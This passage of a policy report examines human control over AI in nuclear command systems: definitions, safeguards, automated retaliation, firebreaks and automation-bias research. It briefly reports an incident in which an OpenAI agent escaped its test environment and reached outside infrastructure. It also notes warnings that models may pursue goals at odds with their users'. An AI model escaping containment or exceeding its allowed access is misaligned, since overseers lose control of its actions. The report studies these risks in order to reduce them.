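Russia does, however, describe practical measures it accepts. Its 2024 list includes timely intervention and deactivation, testing in real operating conditions, and allowing only trained people to control the weapons. The later submission says a "human operator or the upper-level control system" should be able to intervene. Russia's counterparts should ask what "upper-level control system" means, because such a system could itself be a machine.

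### One radar track, three results

Whether an AI system complies with a rule can depend on how the states define its terms, as a made-up example shows. A ground radar detects an object climbing above the horizon. Software measures its speed, height and path, compares them with examples of missile flights, and labels the track "ballistic missile" with 94 per cent confidence. The label appears immediately on officers' screens in a warning centre. They can look at the raw data and telephone another site, but nobody approves the label before it appears. The states' only agreed rule is that AI in NC3 may not carry out an action critical to informing a nuclear decision unless a human is in the loop.

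If NC3 means only the command software that leaders and launch units use to exchange orders, the radar is a sensor outside NC3 and the rule doesn't apply to it. The state could even remove the officers from the warning centre without breaking the rule.

Now suppose NC3 includes early warning, and the critical action is telling the leader that an attack is under way. Officers do this after weighing the software's label against other evidence, so they are in the loop and the software is permitted without changes.

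The result changes again if labelling the track counts as a critical action because every later step depends on it. By analogy with the Pentagon's 2012 wording, a person would then have to authorise the label. The state would have to restrict the software, for instance by withholding each label until an officer had examined the track. That would use up some of the few minutes available for warning.

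| Definition | Status of the software | What the state must change |
|---|---|---|
| NC3 is command software only | Outside the agreement | Nothing |
| NC3 includes early warning; the critical action is declaring an attack | Permitted | Nothing, while officers make the declaration |
| NC3 includes early warning; labelling a track is a critical action | Restricted | An officer must confirm each label first |

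The definition of AI could reverse the last two results. If the agreement covered only machine learning, engineers could replace the trained model with written thresholds for speed and height, and the rule would no longer apply, even though the officers might see the same label.

### What earlier glossaries achieved

Nuclear-armed states have agreed on definitions before. American and Chinese scientists compiled a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms, which, according to the US National Academies, led to an official glossary by the P5. The five governments set up a working group in 2011. In a statement reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *P5 Conferences* (2026), they said it was meant to make their nuclear consultations more efficient.

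China coordinated the first phase of the P5's glossary work, which ended with a published glossary in 2015. A P5 conference in Beijing decided in January 2019 to begin a second phase, according to the foreword of the P5's *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022). China submitted the new edition to the NPT review conference on behalf of all five states, in a working paper dated 31 December 2021 (P5, 2021).

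The glossary was a modest achievement. Five rivals agreed on wording twice, the first time a year after Russia annexed Crimea, but it is hard to point to a dispute the glossary settled or a limit on weapons that followed from it. Some old nuclear terms are still confusing. Su and colleagues note that the Pentagon and State Department tend to say "launch under attack" for what others call launch on warning, although the missiles would leave before any enemy warhead exploded.

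The closest precedent on AI is the Track 2 dialogue (one between unofficial experts) that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The two teams chose to write parallel glossaries so that each could see exactly what the other meant. The American team published its glossary in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Brookings states that none of its definitions is official.

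Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) criticizes the dialogue for not producing a mutually agreed glossary, and says that "meaningful human control" is absent from American terminology. The teams have not produced such a glossary, but they did not set out to write a single text. The phrase is absent from US government terminology, but the American experts' glossary defines it in three parts. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Designers, testers and trainers must have done their work well enough for control to be effective.

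The American glossary's gaps matter more for a nuclear dialogue. It defines command and control in general, but has no entry for NC3 or for a human in or on the loop. Experts can also easily misunderstand each other when they use the term "strategic stability". The glossary defines it as a condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force of any kind, while Su and colleagues use it to mean the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up nuclear forces. A limited conventional war might be compatible with the second definition but not with the first.

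### The costs of being precise

Agreeing on definitions can take years. The P5 took about four years to produce the first edition of their general glossary and almost three to produce the second, and military software can change a great deal in that time. But negotiators who need only half a dozen terms for one agreement can define them for that agreement alone, and can work on the rest of the agenda meanwhile. In May, the think tank CNAS (2026) proposed moving US-Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts, who would be well suited to drafting the definitions. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) records that the two countries' leaders agreed that same month to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which may provide an official setting for the work.

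Definitions can also go out of date, especially if they name a technique. Saltini's warnings in 2023 centred on large models built with the transformer, a network design from 2017, but Saltini acknowledged in the same report that a better design might replace it. An agreement about transformers would then cover the wrong systems. Review dates would help, and Brookings keeps its glossary open to revision for this reason, but it would help more to write definitions that don't name techniques.

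Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. A government that lists its critical actions in detail shows a rival how warnings travel from a sensor to the leader, and therefore which step to deceive or disable. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that defining AI terms publicly could still reduce tension, even though it may be uncomfortable in such a secretive field. This seems right for the terms themselves, since a state can agree on what "in the loop" means without revealing which of its radars an officer monitors. The argument becomes less convincing as the definitions get closer to describing individual systems, because governments would probably keep those details secret.

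Vagueness helps governments to agree. Biden and Xi might not have agreed on a joint sentence at Lima if their officials had first had to define "control". A vague sentence can still be useful as a political signal, and it makes an open reversal embarrassing. It is much less useful after an incident, when each government needs to know whether the other has broken its word. Vagueness can also lose support. India abstained on the 2025 UN resolution partly because states did not share an understanding of the concepts. Loose wording may therefore be good enough for a declaration, but a rule that one state might accuse another of breaking needs tighter wording.

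### Defining tasks instead of technologies

Negotiators could avoid several of these problems by defining what a system does and what happens as a result. Su and colleagues suggest concentrating on specific functions and behaviour. They cite as models the US-Soviet agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities, which regulated what forces did near each other without restricting their equipment. Saalman favours comparing AI's functions in each country, because technical and industry reports reveal more about these than official policies reveal about human control.

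In the radar example, a functional rule might allow any software to label a track but let only officers declare that an attack is under way. It might also prohibit alerting the leader or raising the readiness of nuclear forces on the basis of a label alone. The rule would apply whether the program had learned from examples or followed written rules, and whether or not the radar belonged to NC3. A similar rule about launch orders would cover a new system like Perimeter.

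Saltini proposes a scheme for deciding which functions need the strictest rules. It ranks uses of AI by their possible impact: low for monitoring the condition of equipment, moderate for analysing sensor data, high for suggesting courses of action in a crisis, and very high for autonomous retaliation. Saltini then considers how far the system acts without supervision, and how transparent and reliable the model is. Labelling a radar track would probably count as moderate, but the risk would rise if the label triggered later steps automatically. Saltini designed the scheme to also work for future kinds of model.

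States have already published some of the functions that such a rule would list. Russia's nuclear doctrine refers to receiving data on missile launches, and India's 2003 statement makes a separate council responsible for providing inputs for the decision. Su and colleagues also cite research that found features common to all nuclear-armed states, including a positive decision to use the weapons, high-level discussion, and information from both people and computers. Even the 2022 promise is worded in terms of functions, and a list of functions could replace its vague word "critical".

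The boundaries between functions are also unclear. Displaying the label "ballistic missile, 94 per cent" above a flashing red light is close to declaring an attack, whoever makes the formal announcement. A rule that applies regardless of technology would also cover old automation that armed forces have trusted for decades, and they may resist putting a person back into each step.

Functional wording would help less with the third agenda item, the ban on attacking nuclear command systems with AI or uncrewed systems, because that ban depends on the type of weapon used. The American half of the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary excludes missiles from its definition of "unmanned systems" but defines a guided missile as "an unmanned vehicle". Negotiators would have to decide whether missiles count as uncrewed systems, since a cruise missile and a one-way attack drone can do much the same damage to a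 radar.

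## What would human control over nuclear use require?

Once governments agree on their terms, they still have to decide what people must do. The least demanding promise is that a person makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed only this at Lima. A stronger promise would also cover the information and advice that lead to the decision and the orders that follow it. *AI and Nuclear Command*, a November 2026 magazine feature from the Arms Control Association, argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if agreements between states turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

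Shanahan (2026) said in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the greatest danger may come from AI that speeds up decisions and ends up "shaping what commanders believe to be true", even if it never has authority over the weapons. This is the main reason human control would require more than denying AI that authority.

The table divides a nuclear decision into eight steps. Its last column combines the wording of existing promises with experts' proposals.

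| Step | What AI could do | What "a person decides" rules out | What a stronger promise could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Filter noise and merge satellite and radar tracks | Nothing | Officers can see the unprocessed data |
| Threat assessment | Judge whether a launch is an attack | Nothing | An officer declares the attack after checking evidence the model did not process |
| Advice | Predict the enemy's reaction and recommend a course | Nothing | Advisers tell the leader what came from AI and can dispute it |
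| Options | Choose targets, match weapons to them and rank the results | Nothing | People choose the targets |
| Leader's decision | Order nuclear use | AI giving the order by itself | The leader decides during the crisis and cannot leave the choice to a system set up beforehand |
| Authentication | Check codes and identities | Nothing | Software can reject an order, but only people can accept one |
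| Launch | Pass on the order and fire the weapons | Nothing, once a person has given the order | Crews must act before a weapon leaves |
| Termination | Monitor the fighting and send orders to stop | Nothing | The leader can halt further launches and switch off any automatic system |

### Warning, advice and options

The minimal promise restricts AI at only one of the eight steps, and military use of AI is spreading. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, Richard Correll, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral to" the command's mission, where they help interpret large streams of data. In the statement, as quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), he didn't specify the nuclear tasks involved.

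The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes minimum conditions for these earlier steps. Decision-makers would have to know which assessments AI had generated, be able to challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and keep the authority and time to disregard them. The paper is a commentary on a July 2026 assembly in Rome, where Nobel laureates and other experts called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command.

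The first condition would require a lot of record-keeping. An analyst working on a conventional conflict might use a language model to summarise reports, then write a paper that informs another paper, which reaches the people preparing nuclear options. In 2025 Shanahan called for explicit disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options, and warned that its output can enter such work without attribution. For disclosure to work, each analyst would have to record what the model had contributed and pass that record on.

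An officer needs independent evidence to challenge a model's conclusion. The American rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack provides that evidence today, because a fault in an infrared satellite is unlikely to also appear in a radar. If a single model merged both streams before anyone saw them, one error in the model could make the sensors appear to agree. A stronger promise should therefore require states to keep at least one path from a sensor to an officer that bypasses the model.

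The last condition is the hardest to meet because no software design can guarantee a leader enough time. The European Leadership Network recommends de-alerting, or lowering the readiness of nuclear forces so that they take longer to launch. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Both changes would affect military doctrine far more than a labelling rule would. But a government that kept launch on warning could hardly claim to meet the condition fully, because a president with ten minutes left has little opportunity to question a model's assumptions.

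Time is less of a problem for options that planners prepare in advance. According to Su and colleagues, US Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate, vet and select targets, and the secretary of defense approves the plans. They do this in peacetime, so any delay from requiring people to choose the targets would matter little. AI's speed is more useful once a war has begun and the plans need revising. Kimball would forbid using AI both for choosing targets in war plans and for adaptive targeting after nuclear weapons have been used.

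New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* makes a good argument against such a broad ban. A president who has only minutes to decide can barely compare options today. Software that estimated the military effect and civilian harm of each option might allow more careful choices than the present system does, even if they were worse than choices made over days with a large staff. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the risk that commanders under pressure will receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options". A rule could let software estimate the consequences of options that people have drawn up, but not choose targets or recommend a response. This separation would be imperfect, because a low casualty estimate next to one option works much like a recommendation.

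### Does the promise cost anything?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that any government is unlikely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to give up that power, and in China the authority to launch belongs solely to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the head of the Communist Party. If this is right, the minimal promise only commits these leaders to what they would do anyway.

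It is probably right about today's governments, but their reasons may not last. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He explained that the AI technologies his forces were introducing, even for routine tasks, had not yet been "fully studied and worked out", according to Su and colleagues. Better technology could remove this objection. It is also easier to get states to renounce an option before any of them has built it. A promise that demands little of states today can therefore be worth having, but it doesn't establish human control over the seven other steps.

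Another objection is that human leaders make mistakes too. Kimball points out that the few people with sole authority to order nuclear use already expose the world to "potentially irrational behavior", and argues that computer errors would add to this danger. The American president can order nuclear use without anyone's consent, and the minimal promise would not change that.

A stronger promise could require a second official to agree to nuclear use. During an incoming attack this would take time, and an enemy could block retaliation by killing either official unless the rules named replacements. These drawbacks matter much less if a state is considering using nuclear weapons first, when leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate, as Shanahan notes of some scenarios. The requirement could apply only to first use, and it would guard against a leader's bad judgment whether or not AI had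 contributed to it.

### After the order

Machines already help to block unauthorised launches. Su and colleagues mention permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the prescribed code. These devices can block a launch but can't order one, which is a sensible limit for AI at this step too. AI makes some identity checks less reliable. Shanahan warns that an adversary could fake audio or video of leaders making statements in a crisis, so an order should never depend on an officer or a program recognising the president's voice.

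The minimal promise would let software replace the launch crews, whereas American policy requires "positive human actions" in carrying out a launch order. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a bill that would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. Crews are slower than software, but they might notice that an order makes no sense, for instance because it arrives when there is no sign of a crisis.

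Unlike the Lima statement, American promises also cover decisions to end nuclear use. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so ending nuclear use means holding back weapons that have not yet left and calling back bombers. Taken literally, requiring a person in the loop for these decisions would forbid software from stopping a launch on its own, even an accidental one. Su and colleagues instead suggest a shutdown mechanism that could act as a fail-safe against unintended use. They take the idea from a 2024 commitment by technology companies to shut down AI models that pose intolerable risks. But if an enemy found out how to trigger an automatic stop, it could attack without fear of retaliation. Negotiators would have to choose between the two risks or find a compromise, possibly by letting software delay an order briefly while a person confirms or cancels it.

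### The case for automated retaliation

The best-known American argument for giving a machine more authority is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), by Adam Lowther, who directed research at an institute in Louisiana, and Curtis McGiffin, an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. They argued that the American command system dates from a time when Soviet missiles had to fly from deep inside Soviet territory, which gave the United States enough time to react. They said hypersonic weapons and stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles were reducing the time available to detect an attack, choose a response and send the orders. Deterrence would weaken if an enemy came to believe it could strike before the president could respond. They concluded that the United States might need an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs" (quoted in the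 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux*, 2019).

A loosely worded promise might permit such a system, since a president would have chosen the responses in advance. The stronger promise in the table therefore requires the leader to decide during the crisis.

In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) acknowledged that the article drew mostly critical replies and explained that its provocative title was meant to draw readers to a neglected subject. One reply in War on the Rocks, which had published the original, called an autonomous nuclear command system "a recipe for disaster" and accused Lowther and McGiffin of misreading current trends, exaggerating the nuclear threat and expecting too much of future automation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*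 also considers automated retaliatory launch highly risky and advises states to avoid it.

The danger depends largely on what triggers the system. Perimeter reportedly waited for signs of nuclear explosions. Sensors are much less likely to falsely detect many nuclear explosions than to falsely detect a missile launch. But a system that waited for explosions wouldn't solve the problem Lowther and McGiffin raise, which is the lack of time before the warheads land. To solve it, the system would have to act on warning, and a false alarm could then cause an unprovoked nuclear attack before anyone had a chance to question the alarm.

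Another War on the Rocks article adds that states could use automation for offence as well as deterrence. A government might invade a neighbour and announce that its nuclear weapons will fire automatically if anyone intervenes. This threat would be more credible than an ordinary one because the leader could no longer back down.

Lowther and McGiffin (2024) returned to the argument in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They asked whether the American system would allow a president to make a timely and accurate decision after detecting a launch or an explosion, and answered, "We do not know." This is a fair concern, but the United States can address it and keep people in charge by improving its communications, protecting the president's successors, and relying on submarines that survive a first strike. Automation would be needed only if nobody with authority could survive or reach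 the forces.

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, explains why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. Russia relies more on land-based missiles, which probably makes it more worried about a strike on its leaders. A former commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2018 that Perimeter, its Soviet-era retaliatory launch system, had "even been improved", according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Accounts differ on whether officers made the final decision to launch under the old system. In a dialogue, other states could ask Russia whether a person must still act before Perimeter sends a launch order. Russia could answer without describing the system's sensors or location.

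### Firebreaks, reviews and moratoria

Some proposals aim to make it physically impossible for a machine to launch nuclear weapons on its own. Supporters call these measures firebreaks. Kimball proposes that states build automatic barriers into their command systems to block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. For example, algorithms that help with early warning would have no physical connection to the systems that authorise a launch. A person would have to transfer information between them, so a faulty model, or a hacker who controlled it, could not send a launch order.

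Firebreaks matter more as AI agents spread. Shanahan argues that enforcing prohibitions on an advanced agent is much harder than directing it towards a task, which favours physically disconnecting agents from nuclear systems over relying on written instructions. The European Leadership Network draws a similar lesson from a breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. The incident showed that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, although it did not show that a model could break into nuclear command.

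A physical gap doesn't stop false information, though, because the person who carries the information across may believe it. Firebreaks therefore complement the minimum conditions described earlier but can't replace them.

The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project, run with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, aims to produce a list of specific measures. The partners plan to test the measures in tabletop exercises for the United States, then ask experts on other countries' nuclear operations whether they would work in those countries.

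States can look for weak points without waiting for an agreement. In 2022, the United States held a fail-safe review of its safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken nuclear use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to hold new reviews that take account of AI. The European Leadership Network says that these reviews should check whether an attacker could corrupt a model's data or output and whether people can interrupt an automated process, and that states should repeat them as the technology changes.

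A moratorium on high-risk models would keep some AI out of nuclear command until such reviews are complete, but it is difficult to decide which models count as high-risk. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, warns that deep-learning models are opaque and open to tampering, can produce confident errors, and may pursue goals that differ from their users'. The risk also depends on how a state uses the model. A program that identifies objects in images would be very risky in early warning if nobody checked its output, but it could be useful alongside an independent system. Saltini's test is that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences.

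This suggests limiting a moratorium to certain combinations of model and task, such as the use of large language models in threat assessment and the preparation of nuclear options. Shanahan judged in 2025 that such models were too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. They have since become far more capable, and some of these weaknesses may have shrunk, but in September 2026 Shanahan thought that a year of rapid progress had made the risks worse. A moratorium would need a fixed review date so that states don't keep it after the reasons for it have gone, or drop it merely because a model scores well on ordinary tests.

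### A limit on the risk itself

Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that rules about people or types of AI model are not enough. They say promises to keep humans in the loop offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states also limit the probability of an accidental launch. They base this approach on the regulation of nuclear power.

American nuclear power regulators once relied mainly on prescribing safety equipment. A 1975 study of reactor safety introduced a way to estimate the probability of an accident from the failures that would have to precede it, and regulators expanded this work after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Regulators can set such a target without dictating the design. The commission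 compares this to requiring that a skydiver's parachute open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device.

For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest that states first agree AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. The states could then set a measurable limit, such as a chance of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year. Analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram of how one failure could lead to others, and estimate the probability of each branch.

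Suppose, with invented numbers, that software reports a false attack once every ten years. Backup systems miss the error one time in 100, officers also miss it one time in 100, and a leader who receives the false report orders a launch one time in ten. The annual risk is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

That risk is 1 in a million, ten times the proposed limit. If officers come to trust the software and miss half of the errors that reach them, the risk rises to 1 in 20,000 per year, even though the same people are still in the loop. The example shows why Saltini and Pan want to measure how well a safeguard works as well as whether it exists.

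Finding real numbers would be very hard. The nine nuclear-armed states have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, and none has launched one by accident. Even treated as a perfect test record, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk of an accidental launch is below about 1 in 170 per year for each state. The rest of the estimate would have to come from tests of components and judgments about how people behave in a crisis. An enemy also chooses when and how to interfere, so safeguards that normally fail independently might fail together.

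Saltini and Pan recognise that these methods deal poorly with human and organisational failures, and they would keep several layers of safeguards whatever the estimate showed. They add that if states can't calculate the risk, or find that even the lowest achievable figure is too high, they will have learned how little the promise of human control guarantees. The method looks more useful for comparing designs than for proving that a state has met a limit of 1 in 10 million. Engineers could use it to estimate whether adding a model to a warning centre makes a false alarm more or less likely to reach the leader, which is close to the first goal Saltini and Pan propose.

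### Uncrewed weapons with nuclear warheads

Human control could also fail after launch, if the weapon makes important choices. Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal, because no such system is thought to be operating yet. They add that the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Otherwise a state could describe an autonomous bomber as conventional and fit it with nuclear weapons later.

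There are technical reasons for such a ban too. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, autonomous vehicles have trouble identifying objects reliably, navigating without GPS and resisting cyberattacks. Even if engineers solve these problems, an uncrewed vehicle carrying a nuclear warhead could get lost or fall into an enemy's hands.

The hardest case is Russia's Poseidon torpedo. Vladimir Putin presented it in March 2018 among several weapons meant to get past American missile defences. Whether a ban would cover it depends on what "autonomous" means:

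- If the ban covers weapons that choose their own targets or decide when to attack, Russia could keep Poseidon by having people set the target and order the launch. In that respect it would resemble a very slow ballistic missile.
- If the ban covers uncrewed vehicles that patrol with a nuclear warhead while they wait for orders, the answer depends on how Russia plans to use Poseidon.
- If the ban covers every uncrewed vehicle with a nuclear warhead, it includes Poseidon but also all nuclear missiles, unless the text exempts them.

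Another test is whether people can stop the weapon after launch. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons in which states listed what operators need to be able to do, including interrupt or deactivate a system. Ballistic missiles also fail this test, but they arrive within about half an hour. A torpedo crossing an ocean could take days, during which a war might end or a warning prove false, so a way to recall it would be more valuable. It would also be harder to provide, because radio signals travel poorly through seawater.

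Russia is unlikely to give up its Poseidon torpedo to satisfy a definition of human control. A first agreement could instead prohibit uncrewed nuclear patrols and weapons that select their own targets. Russia might be able to accept this and keep the torpedo, and the rule would still prevent the uses that leave people with the least control.

### Would the principle legitimise nuclear use?

Su and colleagues report that officials from some governments without nuclear weapons have objected in private meetings to the principle of human control, because it might imply that nuclear use is acceptable as long as a person orders it. This concern explains why the United States removed the sentence on nuclear weapons from its political declaration on military AI in November 2023. US officials told Saltini in confidence that they removed it to win support from more countries, particularly in the Global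 South and among parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. By September 2024 the declaration had 55 endorsements.

The objection has some merit when applied to the 2022 wording, which refers to "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". A government that considers all nuclear use illegal has good reason not to endorse that phrase. To reassure such governments, the 2024 Blueprint for Action added that human control was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

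Negotiators could avoid more of the problem by wording the promise as a prohibition, such as "no AI system may order, authorise or carry out a nuclear launch by itself". This wording would not describe what people are entitled to do. Nuclear-armed states could agree on it among themselves, and other governments could later support it without accepting that anyone has a right to use nuclear weapons.

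## Do people judge well when machines advise them?

A person in the loop is a safeguard only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. People may accept a machine's advice when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion). In a nuclear warning centre, automation bias could turn a false alarm into a war, and algorithm aversion could lead officers to dismiss a real attack.

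### The false alarm of September 1983

The best-known case of a person overruling a nuclear warning system took place shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations with Washington were very tense. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack.

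Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors what was happening. He thought it odd that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles when it had about a thousand land-based missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing, although it was too early for them to detect much. He decided the alarm was false. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that he did not report the warning up the chain of command. In later interviews, Petrov said he did telephone headquarters, but to report a malfunction, and that he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. No missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile plumes.

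The incident shows that a person can catch an error that a warning system misses. Petrov could compare the warning with his own idea of what an American attack would look like, which the satellite system could not do. But one case can't show how often people would do the same. Petrov became famous because he was right, and nobody can know what another officer would have done in his place. It is also uncertain whether he prevented a war, since his superiors would still have had to believe the report and the leadership would have had to order a launch.

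His reasoning could also have misled him. If the fault had falsely shown 500 missiles instead of five, the same reasoning would have led him to conclude that the attack was real. And a real attack aimed at the Soviet leadership might have begun with only a few missiles.

Another Soviet computer did harm in the same year. A program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike, but its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing fears, so its estimates reflected the same error and neither could be used to correct the other. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to a scare in which Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

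Accidents with conventional weapons show people both wrongly rejecting a machine's output and relying on it too much. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In 2003 faults in the automated tracking and identification of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that the established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. An order to distrust the computer might have helped the Patriot crews, but not the crew of the Vincennes.

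### Why a good sensor gives mostly false alarms

Petrov's doubts also made sense statistically, because nuclear attacks are so rare. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that an attack is under way each time a sensor checks for missiles. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks when there is no attack.

In 100 million checks there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore:

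990 ÷ (990 + 100,000) ≈ 0.0098

That is about 1 per cent, even though the sensor is right in 99.9 per cent of checks. People often overlook this because they focus on the sensor's accuracy and forget how rare the event is.

A second sensor with the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm about 980 of the 990 detected attacks and only 100 of the 100,000 false alarms. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is 980 ÷ 1,080, or about 91 per cent.

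The second sensor adds much less if it shares the first one's errors, perhaps because the same software processes both signals. If it repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms, it confirms 50,000 of them, and the chance of a real attack is about 2 per cent. The table shows this case and some others.

| What the sensors report | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% |
| Two alarms, independent sensors | 91% |
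| Two alarms, second sensor repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms | 9% |
| Two alarms, second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 2% |
| One alarm, and an independent second sensor sees nothing | 0.01% |
| One alarm from an improved sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| One alarm in a crisis, when the prior chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

The last row shows why false alarms are most dangerous in a crisis. Leaders who already think an attack is fairly likely have good reason to take an alarm more seriously, and are less likely to recognise a false one. Errors shared between sensors also do more harm in a crisis. If two sensors reported an attack during the crisis in the table, leaders who believed the sensors were independent would be 99.9 per cent sure that it was real. If the second sensor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the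 actual probability would be about 66 per cent.

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, least of all the prior chance of an attack. An enemy might also blind one sensor, and its failure to detect an attack would then mean little. But the comparison between independent and shared errors doesn't depend on the exact figures. It supports the American two-sensor rule and keeping at least one sensor's data out of any shared AI model.

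The improved sensor in the table represents what AI might contribute. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would help considerably, although 91 per cent of the remaining alarms would still be false. But people might also become less likely to recognise false alarms. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review of research on automation bias, which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when the automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the improved sensor made officers ten times as likely to let a false alarm through, the same number of false alarms would reach the leader as before.

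### Experiments on following advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, respond to advice from AI. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

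People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice in about 20 per cent of rounds, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

These figures measure reliance more than bias, because they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. The participants also had good reason to want help. Even in the untimed practice rounds, they got only about 53 per cent of answers right, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

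Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

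Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a program made little difference. This is encouraging, because an adviser's testing record is a better basis for trust than whether it is human.

Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but it is hard to tell how much of this was algorithm aversion. Judging by the total number of trials, the figure seems to include rounds in which participants had already given the right answer and the AI agreed with them, so there was nothing to reject. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from participants' confidence in their own first answers.

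The cadets' training may explain why they followed bad advice less often than the public did, but the comparison can't prove it because the groups differed in other ways. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against the public's 52 per cent. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

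Neither experiment came close to reproducing the conditions in a warning centre. Mistakes had no consequences, and the cadets had no experience of nuclear warning. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them more willing to keep that answer. An officer whose screen immediately labels a radar track "ballistic missile" would not have formed an opinion first. The experiments also left out errors of omission, such as missing a real attack because the machine gave no alert.

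### The temptation to remove the human

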